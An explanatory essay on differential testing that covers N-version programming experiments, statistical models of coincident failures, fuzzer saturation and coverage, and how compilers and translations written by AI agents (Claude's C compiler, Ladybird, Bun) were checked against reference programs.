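Differential testing misses a fault on a given input only if every program being compared returns the same wrong answer. The faults it can find therefore depend on how often separately written programs make the same mistake.

Most research on this question concerns N-version programming, which is a way of running software rather than testing it. Several teams write the same program separately, the finished versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. This needs more independence than testing does. Suppose three programs run on an input whose correct answer is 7:

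| Answers | Differential testing | N-version programming |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 9 | discrepancy | uses 7, which is correct |
| 7, 8, 9 | discrepancy | has no majority |
| 7, 9, 9 | discrepancy | uses 9, which is wrong |
| 9, 9, 9 | no discrepancy | uses 9, which is wrong |

A tester misses the fault only in the last row, but voting fails in the last three.

Some systems run two versions of a program and stop if their outputs disagree. Knight and Leveson mention two early examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The Airbus A310's flap control ran two programs and disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when the outputs of its two programs disagreed. Such a system gives a wrong answer without warning only if both programs make the same error, and a tester comparing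 their outputs would miss that error too.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The case for N-version programming rested on the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. If two such programs each fail on one input in 1,000, both would fail on only one input in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986.

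Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, all working from the same specification. The program reads a set of radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

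Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a twenty-eighth program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a single group of classmates wasn't the cause.

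Some students had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but small angles have almost identical cosines. The cosines of 0.1° and 0.2° both round to 1.0000, so a comparison with limited precision can treat the two angles as equal. Other students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. The angle between such points can be 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of these cases.

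Different mistakes could also cause failures on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, 1990) concluded that some special cases were difficult for several parts of the program. For example, three points almost in a line could cause trouble for both code that measures an angle and code that fits a circle.

### The dispute over the experiment

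Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who co-invented N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics blamed the result on students working casually on a class assignment, with too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of UCLA's experiments. They acknowledged that this comparison might be unfair, because UCLA may have chosen especially difficult inputs. UCLA had also used students. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

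Avizienis also thought the task was too small for the programs to differ much. Its specification was six pages long, while a later UCLA experiment used a 64-page specification. But the longer specification told programmers which algorithms to use, so Knight and Leveson argued that it left the programmers less room to differ.

The critics said the later UCLA experiment had produced a different result, with only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that the programmers removed before their programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this was a count of faults in the code, not of inputs on which programs failed together, and that different faults can cause failures on the same input. As far as they could find, UCLA had never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, did test this, using 20 programs from four universities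 and a development method close to UCLA's, and also found that failures were not independent.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised another objection that matters more for testing. He argued that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs agree with each other, while Knight and Leveson had counted every case where a majority failed. They replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when one is needed. That is a good reply for an aircraft, but a tester benefits when two programs are wrong in different ways, because their outputs then differ. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs where a comparison could have missed a shared error.

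Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence didn't hold for their particular problem. Voting still helped, since a single program failed on an average of 700 inputs in a million and a group of three failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on about 1 in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, caution that these are averages, and that some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

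Whether implementations fail independently matters most for systems that must almost never fail. Knight and Leveson cite a US aviation requirement of at most one critical failure in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

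### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Programmers could write many different programs for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the chance that one of these programs, picked at random, fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs, E[θ], is the chance that a random program fails on a random input.

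If two programmers work independently, the chance that both programs fail on one particular input x is θ(x) times θ(x). The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this square:

```
P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)
```

The second step follows from the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both implementations would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely for real software.

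Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on the rest:

```
one program fails:              0.01 * 0.5  = 0.005
both fail, if independent:      0.005²      = 0.000025
both fail, in fact:             0.01 * 0.5² = 0.0025
```

Two programs fail on the same input a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other program's chance of failing rises from the usual 0.5% to 50%.

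In this example, voting among three programs doesn't help, because the chance that at least two of them fail on a hard input is 50%, the same as for one program. If 60% of programs failed on each hard input, the majority would fail on 64.8% of those inputs, so voting would be worse than using a single program. Eckhardt and Lee also calculated a milder case, with an average failure rate of one in 5,000. Reducing this to less than one in a billion would take 17 versions, although five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

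The same numbers are much less of a problem for a tester. Averaged over many possible pairs of programs, exactly one program is wrong on half of the hard inputs, and each of those inputs produces a discrepancy. With three programs, all three fail on only one hard input in eight, and even then their answers may differ.

A tester also doesn't need a discrepancy on every failing input. A fault stays hidden from the comparison only if all the other programs give the same wrong answer wherever it causes a failure. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study with Susan Brilliant that examined this condition for the 27 programs. Faults very rarely caused failures on exactly the same inputs. Usually the failures overlapped on only some inputs.

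For example, the straight-line mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those same inputs. Even if both gave the same wrong answer on those 37, comparing the programs on the other 194 would reveal the fault in the first. After its author fixed it, comparing them on the 37 would reveal the fault in the second.

### Why C compilers rarely agree on a wrong answer

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers print the same wrong checksum, and they report that a vote among several compilers always had a clear and correct winner.

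Yang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this is because most compiler bugs are in the code that works on a program's internal form, and different compilers use very different internal forms. A C program that triggers a faulty optimisation in LLVM may look quite different inside GCC and cause no trouble there.

The idea fits an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model by Littlewood and Miller, which Littlewood and colleagues describe. If two programs are developed by different methods, A and B, an input may be hard for one and easy for the other:

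```
P(both fail) = E[θA * θB] = E[θA] * E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)
```

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the programs fail together less often than independence predicts. For example, if programs written with method A failed only on 1% of inputs, and programs written with method B only on a different 1%, they would never fail together. Developers can try to make different inputs hard for each team by requiring the teams to use different programming languages or designs, as Airbus did for the A320's flight controls.

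The compiler evidence has two limits. Yang and colleagues would not have noticed if every compiler had printed the same wrong checksum. Compilers can also fail on the same program without printing the same checksum. One version of LLVM miscompiled about 7.5% of the test programs and GCC 3.0.0 about 0.042%, so if their failures were independent, both would miscompile about 31 programs in a million. Such failures would normally produce two different wrong checksums, which the tester would see as a discrepancy.

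### Why the size of the output matters

When two programs fail on the same input for unrelated reasons, they are less likely to give the same answer if there are many possible wrong answers. If k wrong answers are equally likely, the programs match with probability 1/k. A 32-bit checksum has more than four billion values, so unrelated errors almost never match. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two programs that both get it wrong always agree.

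Two unrelated bugs are therefore more likely to produce the same wrong answer in SMT solvers and TLS libraries than in compilers. If two solvers are both wrong about a formula, as Z3 and CVC4 were about one string formula, their answers match even if the bugs are unrelated.

When two implementations give the same wrong answer, testers can sometimes still detect the failure by comparing error messages. Suppose two TLS libraries wrongly reject a valid certificate with different error messages, one blaming its date and the other its name. Comparing the messages would reveal the disagreement. This doesn't help if both libraries wrongly accept a certificate, which is the more dangerous error, because libraries give no reason for accepting. Comparing messages also produces more discrepancies that aren't bugs.

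A large output only makes it less likely that different errors produce the same result by chance. If two compilers both evaluated `true < 'a'` as false, they would print the same wrong checksum however many bits it had.

### How programs lose their independence

The simplest way for implementations to fail on the same inputs is to share code. LibreSSL began in 2014 as a copy of OpenSSL, so any fault from before the split could be in both, like the wrong remainder that OpenSSL shared with BoringSSL. If a tester took a majority vote among these three and two unrelated libraries, one old fault could make the wrong answer win three to two. Comparing related libraries can still expose faults that developers added after the split, but their results shouldn't count as separate votes.

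Programs with no code in common can still contain the same misreading of the specification. Knight and Leveson didn't think their specification was to blame for the joint failures in their experiment. But when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), they traced many joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Keeping the teams apart doesn't prevent such misreadings and may make them more likely. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because developing them would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

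In some documented cases, most TLS libraries were wrong. In the Frankencerts experiment, most libraries rejected a valid chain because they misapplied the path length. If GnuTLS had made that mistake too, it would have come to light only because MatrixSSL was missing the check. Trail of Bits also found that most libraries miscounted path lengths. The company had expected answers for its tests, so it didn't have to rely on a majority vote among the libraries.

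Developers may also copy a rival's behaviour on purpose. Clang, LLVM's C compiler, supports many of GCC's additions to C so that programmers can switch compilers without rewriting their code. The C standard doesn't define these additions, so Clang's developers may have to check what GCC does in unclear cases. The two compilers will then agree even if GCC's behaviour was a mistake.

Differential testing can itself cause this kind of copying. A test script reported GCC's mistake as a bug in PalmSource's compiler. If PalmSource's developers had trusted the script and changed their compiler to match GCC, both compilers would have had the same bug, and comparing them would no longer have revealed it.

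## What a run without disagreements shows

Even if the compared programs never make the same mistake, a run without discrepancies doesn't prove that they are correct, because the tests may have missed every input on which one of them fails. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests and on which inputs the generator can produce.

### How often the program could still fail

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs from a generator. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest p that remains is the solution of:

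```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n * ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3
p = 3/n, approximately
```

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very close when p is small. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in a large study or 12% in a small one.

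For 200,000 tests, roughly the number Regehr ran overnight on a repaired version of Claude's C compiler, the limit is 0.000015, or one failure in about 67,000 programs. A run of that size would miss a fault triggered by one input in a million with probability 0.999999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.82. The tester would need three million tests for a 95% chance of triggering it. The limit applies to all the faults combined. Fifteen faults that each affect a different one-millionth of the inputs have a total failure rate of 0.000015, which is still consistent with a run without disagreements.

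The calculation assumes the tests are independent. Csmith's programs are independent if each starts from new random numbers, but 300 formulas made by successive changes to one SMT formula are not, so they provide less evidence than 300 unrelated formulas. The count also restarts whenever a developer changes the program. The limit covers only failures the comparison can detect, so it excludes inputs on which all the programs give the same wrong answer.

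A tester usually knows something about the program before the run starts. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for including such knowledge in the calculation, particularly when the result will inform a later decision. For example, Csmith found miscompilations in every compiler Yang and colleagues tested, so it would be reasonable to expect that a new compiler still had some after a short run without disagreements.

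No practical number of tests can show that the most critical software is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

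### Inputs the generator doesn't produce

The 3/n limit applies only to inputs chosen the way the generator chooses them. Csmith never writes code that compares strings, so it could run forever without finding a bug in how GCC optimises string comparisons. Groce and Regehr give this example in *The Saturation Effect in Fuzzing* and believe that almost every generator has similar gaps.

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so even a correct limit on the failure rate for random inputs doesn't show whether a program is secure. Random messages would almost never have exposed wolfSSL's incomplete ML-KEM check, but an attacker who changed the right bytes could recover the private key.

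A programmer can also make a fault rare on purpose:

```c
if (x == 7316480295518846213)
    return wrong_answer;
```

If x is a random 64-bit number, each test has a one in 18 quintillion chance of triggering this fault. The person who wrote the line can trigger it every time, but a tester who ran a billion tests a second for a year would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding it.

### Why generators stop finding bugs

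A new generator often finds many bugs at first. As developers fix them, it finds fewer, until it finds almost none. Testers call this saturation. A different generator may then find many more bugs in the same program.

Groce and Regehr give two reasons why testing misses the remaining bugs. The generator can't produce programs that trigger some of them, such as those in string comparisons, and others can be triggered but are extremely rare. Livinskii and colleagues noticed that one compiler bug might affect 1% of test programs, another 0.01% and a third 0.0001%. On average, a tester would need 100 programs to find the first, 10,000 for the second and a million for the third. If each further bug is a hundred times rarer, finding it takes a hundred times as much computing. Böhme and Falk, whom Groce and Regehr cite, also found that the computing needed to find more distinct bugs rises exponentially.

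A three-day run without disagreements can miss bugs that the same generator has found before. Livinskii and colleagues took 22 LLVM crash bugs that YARPGen had already found and tried to find them again. Thirteen didn't appear in 72 hours of testing on a 16-core machine.

Groce and Regehr describe saturation in a campaign against the compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. They started in early February, quickly found a few bugs, and then found nothing new for days. On 21 February they added new ways of changing the test programs, which exposed more bugs. They then needed over a month and more than a billion compilations to find a few others. In May they replaced their seeds, which had come only from the compiler's syntax tests, with all the Solidity files in its test directory. This exposed several new bugs, including some in a component that the earlier tests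 had never run.

### How testers find more bugs after saturation

Testers can then write a new generator, as YARPGen's developers did after Csmith had stopped finding many bugs. *RVISmith* (2025) presents a generator for a group of vector operations that YARPGen doesn't support. Vector operations process several numbers at once. Testers can also look for new ways to change existing programs. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) derives such changes from records of past compiler bugs.

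An easier answer is to change the generator's probabilities, as YARPGen does at the start of each run. Swarm testing similarly chooses new settings for an existing generator before each test, for example by leaving out some language features entirely.

Livinskii and colleagues measured the effect of YARPGen's generation policies on the nine LLVM bugs they could find again. Four appeared only with the policies turned on. Two of those appeared just once in 72 hours, which could have been luck, but the other two appeared 9 and 21 times. The policies also made some bugs rarer. One appeared 5,843 times with the policies and 27,922 times without them. Livinskii and colleagues therefore suggest turning the policies off for some of the runs.

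Relaxing the generator's rules can also expose bugs that it would otherwise miss. In July 2019 Regehr reported that a million Csmith tests had run overnight on LLVM without a crash or a miscompilation. By the 3/n rule, LLVM's failure rate on Csmith programs was probably below three in a million. Even-Mendoza and colleagues later tested GCC and LLVM for six months with both Csmith and CsmithEdge, their version with relaxed rules, and ran a shorter test on Microsoft's compiler. CsmithEdge found seven new miscompilation bugs, five in GCC and one each in LLVM and Microsoft's compiler, while Csmith found none.

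In outline, this code triggered the LLVM bug:

```c
unsigned x = 1;
if (!x)
    i = 7 % (p == q);
```

The pointers p and q are different, so `p == q` is 0 and the remainder would require a division by zero. The program never reaches that line, because x is 1. LLVM moved the calculation in front of the `if`, and the program crashed. Csmith normally puts a check around every remainder, and the bug appeared only after CsmithEdge relaxed those checks. The bug affected LLVM versions from 2018 and 2020, so it was almost certainly there during the run of a million tests without disagreements.

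New generators and relaxed rules only postpone saturation. Even-Mendoza and colleagues mention a report that LLVM had already become resistant to YARPGen too.

### The coverage puzzle

Developers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. Line coverage counts lines of code, function coverage counts functions, and branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of decisions such as if-statements. Yang and colleagues expected Csmith's programs to run large parts of the compilers that the existing test suites had missed. They measured the coverage of each compiler's own test suite, then added 10,000 Csmith programs:

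| Tests | Lines | Functions | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC test suite | 75.13% | 82.23% | 46.26% |
| GCC test suite and Csmith | 75.58% | 82.41% | 47.11% |
| LLVM test suite | 74.54% | 72.90% | 59.22% |
| LLVM test suite and Csmith | 74.69% | 72.95% | 59.48% |

Every increase in code coverage was less than one percentage point, which Yang and colleagues called a negative result. Yet Csmith had found hundreds of bugs that the test suites had missed.

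YARPGen's results were puzzling in the same way. Compiling its programs alone executed only about a third of the lines in GCC and LLVM. When Livinskii and colleagues added the programs to the compilers' test suites, line coverage rose by 0.11 percentage points in LLVM and 1.03 in GCC.

The likely explanation is the same as for the SMT solvers: a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault. This function fails only for one combination of inputs:

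```c
int f(int a, int b) {
    int d = 1;
    if (a) d = 0;
    if (b) return 10 / d;
    return d;
}
```

The tests a = 1, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1 together run every line and produce both outcomes of each `if`. All three coverage measures are 100%, but neither test divides by zero, which happens only when a and b are both 1.

Path coverage would reveal the gap, because it counts each route through the code separately. This function has four paths, and the two tests run only two of them. Yang and colleagues suspected that Csmith's programs would add more to path coverage, or to a measure of the different values that variables take. But thirty independent if-statements in a row have more than a billion paths, so a tester can't run every path even in a small part of a compiler.

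New paths don't always lead to new bugs. Groce and Regehr report that a fuzzer can keep finding new paths through a compiler for weeks, but many of them are probably just different ways for the parser to reject a program.

Coverage is therefore more useful for finding gaps than for deciding when testing is complete. Tests can't find a fault in a line they never run. A coverage report would draw attention to the planted fault above, because the line that returns the wrong answer would never have run. But even when a line has run, the tests may not have used the values that make it fail.

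Counting how often each piece of code runs gives a little more information. *Sysyphuzz* describes this approach for the Linux kernel, where coverage has almost stopped growing after years of fuzzing by Google. Some pieces of code run extremely often, while many run rarely, fewer than 30 times on average. If a piece of code has run 30 times without failing, and the runs were independent, its failure rate could still be about 10%. *Sysyphuzz* is therefore designed to run the neglected pieces more often.

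### Planted faults and undiscovered bugs

A more direct way to judge a generator is to put known faults into a program and count how many the generator's tests detect. Mutation analysis does this by making many copies of the program, each with a small change, such as `<=` instead of `<`. A run without disagreements on the original program is better evidence if the same tests detect 95 of 100 such faults than if they detect only 20.

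Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) recommend comparing fuzzers by mutation analysis, which plants faults in a program and counts how many the tests detect. They call it the gold standard for judging tests. A test detects a fault only if it runs the faulty line, which coverage also measures, and produces a visibly wrong result. Testers can make the planted faults as hard to find as they like, so a good fuzzer doesn't soon find them all.

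Planted faults may not resemble real ones. Changing one operator, for example, doesn't reproduce a bug that appears only when two optimisations conflict. Testers can avoid this problem by using old bugs instead. In one such test, YARPGen found nine of 22 known LLVM crash bugs in 72 hours, although it had already found each of the 22 at least once.

Testers can also estimate how much they have yet to discover. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, notes that fuzzer users want to know what a campaign that finds no bugs guarantees and when they can safely stop. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrows ecologists' method for estimating how many species they haven't seen. If a biologist keeps catching the same ten kinds of butterfly, there are probably few others nearby, but when many kinds have turned up only once, the next catch could easily be a new one.

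The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number:

```
chance that the next test finds something new
    = things seen exactly once / number of tests
```

Suppose 200,000 tests have triggered twelve different bugs, three of them only once. The chance that the next test triggers a new bug is about 3/200,000, or 0.000015. If the tests have triggered no bugs, this formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. Every test takes a path through the program even if it triggers no bug, so *STADS* counts paths and uses the chance of finding a new one as a measure of the remaining risk.

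The main limit of this estimate, as with the 3/n rule, is that it assumes the generator stays the same. It could not have predicted the bugs that Groce and Regehr found in the Solidity compiler after they changed their seeds. Counting new paths is also an imperfect substitute for counting new bugs. In the Solidity campaign, the fuzzer kept finding new paths throughout, even in the weeks when it found no bugs. A bug that depends on a particular value can also go undetected on a path that the tests have already run.

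## Testing AI-written code against a trusted older program

In February 2026 Anthropic published a C compiler that its model Claude had written. Testers could treat it like any other compiler, using the existing generators Csmith and YARPGen to produce test programs and GCC and LLVM as reference implementations. When a model writes a program by translating a working one into another language, the original program is an even closer reference.

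### Finding the faulty files in the Linux kernel

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a C compiler meant to build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* explains that each copy repeatedly chose a task, changed the shared code and ran tests, without a person directing it. The copies wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, for just under $20,000.

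The agents began with ordinary compiler test suites. These contain hundreds of small programs with known results, so each agent could fix a different failure. The agents couldn't divide the work this way when compiling the kernel, because it is one enormous program. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini got them moving again with GCC. A compiler translates each source file of a C program separately, and a linker then joins the results, so two compilers can each translate part of the same program. Carlini's test script had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler the rest. If that kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files that Claude's compiler had translated. If it failed, the script gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again. With eight files, of which Claude's compiler mishandles only file 6, the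 search might go like this:

```
Claude's compiler    GCC            kernel
5 6 7 8              1 2 3 4        fails
5 6                  1 2 3 4 7 8    fails
5                    all others     works
6                    all others     fails
```

Each agent could now work on a different bug in a different file, until Claude's compiler could translate every file. Even then, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Suppose the kernel fails only if Claude's compiler translates both file 3 and file 6:

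```
Claude's compiler    GCC            kernel
1 2 3 4              5 6 7 8        works
5 6 7 8              1 2 3 4        works
3 6                  all others     fails
```

If a failure appears only when files 3 and 6 are tested together, testing each half of the files separately would miss the failure if they fall in different halves. Trying every pair would take too long, since 3,000 files form about 4.5 million pairs. Carlini therefore used delta debugging, which removes small groups of files from a failing set and so can keep files 3 and 6 together.

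Carlini doesn't explain these failures, but a mistake in how code in one file passes a value to code in another could cause them. For example, a function in file 3 might return a one-byte number to code in file 6 in a 64-bit processor register. On common PC systems, the function may leave anything in the other 56 bits, and the calling code must ignore them. If Claude's compiler left stray bits there in file 3 and didn't ignore them in file 6, the kernel would fail. If GCC compiled file 3 and happened to leave zeros, or compiled file 6 and ignored the stray bits, the kernel would work.

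This search locates faults well but detects them poorly, because it checks only whether the kernel works and doesn't compare calculated values. If the compiler mistranslated a driver for a device that the test machine didn't have, the kernel would still start. The finished compiler built working kernels for three processor families and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, but random programs soon exposed basic errors in it.

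### Eleven bugs in the new compiler

The short test with Csmith and YARPGen mentioned earlier came from a report on the project's GitHub page. The compiler miscompiled about 14% of the Csmith programs, almost twice the share that the worst LLVM version miscompiled in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

The report made Regehr curious about how wrong the compiler was. Regehr repeatedly compiled YARPGen's programs with it, shrank each program that failed and gave it to Codex to fix the bug and add a regression test. Codex had no other guidance but could use GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs produced no miscompilations.

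Regehr then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs on the repaired compiler, and it didn't miscompile any of them either. This second run is the better evidence that the repairs were general, because Codex had seen only YARPGen programs and couldn't have fitted its fixes to Csmith's. By the 3/n rule, rare bugs could still remain.

The important lines of one shortened program amount to this:

```c
unsigned a = 3357492005;
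int b = a / (long)3;
printf("%d\n", b);
```

On the 64-bit system that Regehr used, a `long` has 64 bits, so C converts `a` to a 64-bit number before the division without changing its value, and the program should print 1119164001. Regehr doesn't give the wrong output or say which compiler fix belongs to this program, but one of the fixes fits it well. In the bug it corrected, the compiler replaced some 64-bit divisions with a faster calculation for signed 32-bit numbers. That is safe only if the number is at most 2,147,483,647, but the compiler wrongly treated many larger unsigned numbers as within this limit. If the division read `a` as a signed 32-bit number, its value would be −937,475,291 and the result would be −312,491,763.

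Another bug made the compiler ignore type conversions when it tried to evaluate conditions in advance. These conversions can change a value. For example, `(unsigned char)256` is 0 because a one-byte number keeps only the lowest eight bits. An `if` with this condition should skip its body, but a compiler that ignores the conversion uses 256 and treats the condition as true.

According to Codex's descriptions, 10 of the 11 bugs involved the size or sign of integers, a part of C that Ubuntu's version of GCC also got wrong in 2008. The other made a branch depend on the wrong value. Regehr thought most of them were mistakes a programmer would make after reading the C standard carelessly. He couldn't remember random testing ever finding such a bug in GCC, and recalled perhaps one or two in LLVM's C compiler when it was very new.

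In mature compilers, most of the bugs that random testing finds are in complicated optimisations. At least seven of the 11 bugs in Claude's compiler were also in code meant to simplify or speed up programs. The main difference is that Claude's mistakes were more elementary. One optimisation replaced 64-bit operations with 32-bit ones without allowing for cases where the sign mattered, whereas the LLVM bug that Orion exposed occurred only when two optimisations conflicted.

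Regehr concluded that, for the part of C that the two generators use, the compiler had been only 11 fixes away from "giving a reasonable impression of being correct". The agents could easily have designed the compiler so narrowly around their original tests that no small set of fixes would have helped.

Regehr claimed only that Codex's fixes seemed to work, and did not want to study the code. Regehr was sure that the compiler had more bugs in parts of C that neither generator covers, and thought the compiler was too limited to be even a useful prototype for people who build production compilers.

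### Faults that valid programs can't reveal

Csmith and YARPGen generate only valid programs, so they can't test whether a compiler reports errors in invalid ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, a blog post by an experienced compiler developer, found that Claude's compiler often failed to report them. For example, it accepted arithmetic on structs and conflicting declarations of the same name, both of which C requires a compiler to report. The post suggests this is because Claude learned from published code, which almost always compiles and so contains few such errors. TLS libraries also had missing checks, which only invalid certificates could expose.

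Comparing outputs also can't reveal an optimisation that does nothing. If a program calculates `a * b` twice, an optimiser can often calculate it once and reuse the result. Claude's compiler contained code for this, but the machine code from a few tests in *Shape of Code* showed that the optimisation hadn't happened. The program's output is the same either way, so a tester would have to compare the size or speed of the machine code, as Italiano and Cummins did when they looked for missed optimisations.

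GCC and LLVM may also be less independent of Claude's compiler than they seem. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and is well placed to recognise its design, judges in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that Claude learned the source code of both in training and effectively translated large parts of it into Rust. *Shape of Code* searched for a selection of the new compiler's comments elsewhere and found no matches, but that is weak evidence against translation because a translator can rewrite comments.

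If Lattner is right, the new compiler could share some of GCC's or LLVM's mistakes. The 11 bugs that Regehr found were probably Claude's own, since they weren't the kind that testers find in GCC.

### Ladybird's JavaScript engine

The independence of the reference matters less when a model is asked to translate an existing program, because the new code is supposed to do what the old program does. The developers of Ladybird, an open-source web browser, used a model to translate part of their JavaScript engine. That part turns JavaScript into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, and then into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the engine carries out.

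*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how Andreas Kling, the project's founder, used hundreds of short instructions to direct Claude Code and Codex as they translated the C++ code into about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. From the start, he required the two versions to produce exactly the same bytes.

This is a much stricter comparison than testers can make between GCC and LLVM, whose machine code always differs. Two correct compilers might keep the result of `x = a + b` in different places, for example slot 3 and slot 5. That difference is harmless, but a tester comparing the instructions would have to sort through thousands like it. Kling had the Rust code choose its slots the way the C++ code did, so every remaining difference deserved attention. Unlike Csmith's checksum, the comparison can also catch a wrong instruction that has no visible effect on the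 test program.

Kling compared the two versions' syntax trees and bytecode on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, and 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests, and found no differences. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running at once and checked that their output matched for every script. According to Ladybird (2026), the Rust version became the default that month, but the developers kept the old one, and anyone can still run the two together by changing one setting. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI coding tools, thought that being able to compare output with a trusted program made this kind of work much safer.

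### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to get rid of recurring memory errors by moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig over 11 days in May 2026. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

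Sumner's two main safeguards were Bun's existing test suite and code review. The test suite is written in TypeScript and could test either the Zig or the Rust version without changes. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests that made almost 1.4 million checks. In the review, at least two further copies of Claude looked for reasons why each piece of code might be wrong, and Sumner read many of the Zig and Rust files side by side. Neither safeguard involved giving both versions the same new inputs and comparing their outputs.

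Every test passed on all six supported systems before Sumner merged the Rust code into the main version. Anthropic, which owns Bun, confirms in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that 19 regressions (things that worked before the change and then stopped working) appeared afterwards. Sumner's team has fixed them all.

Most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Bun's Zig code had a line of this form:

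```
assert(insert_file() == expected);
```

One line in Bun's Zig code uses `assert` to check the result of adding a file to a list. In Zig, the file is always added. The agents translated `assert` as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which Rust removes, along with everything inside it, from the version that users receive. Bun then stopped adding the file, and some web pages no longer updated properly while developers were working on them. Bun's own test builds still worked, so a tester would have had to compare the Zig and Rust versions that users run to catch the bug.

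Another regression involved text in an encoding that uses two-byte units. If the text had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last byte and the Rust version crashed. Differential testing would probably have found this quickly if the generator had started some inputs with the two-byte mark that identifies the encoding, because about half of all random lengths are odd.

A third bug made one command display the name of the package oxfmt as "oxfmtr". The Zig version replaced colour codes in a message before inserting the name, but the Rust version replaced them afterwards, which damaged the text around the name. Comparing the two versions' output for that command would have shown the extra letter.

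Random inputs would hardly ever have exposed a fourth bug. An agent had left a temporary value in the code, which lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but few testers would generate a project that large.

Bun had 19 known regressions and Ladybird's tests found none, but this doesn't show that Kling's method was better. Bun's Rust code is about 30 times as long as Ladybird's, and at Bun's rate, Ladybird's 25,000 lines would contain an average of only 0.6 regressions. Ladybird's figure also comes from tests run before the change, while Bun's includes faults that people found afterwards.

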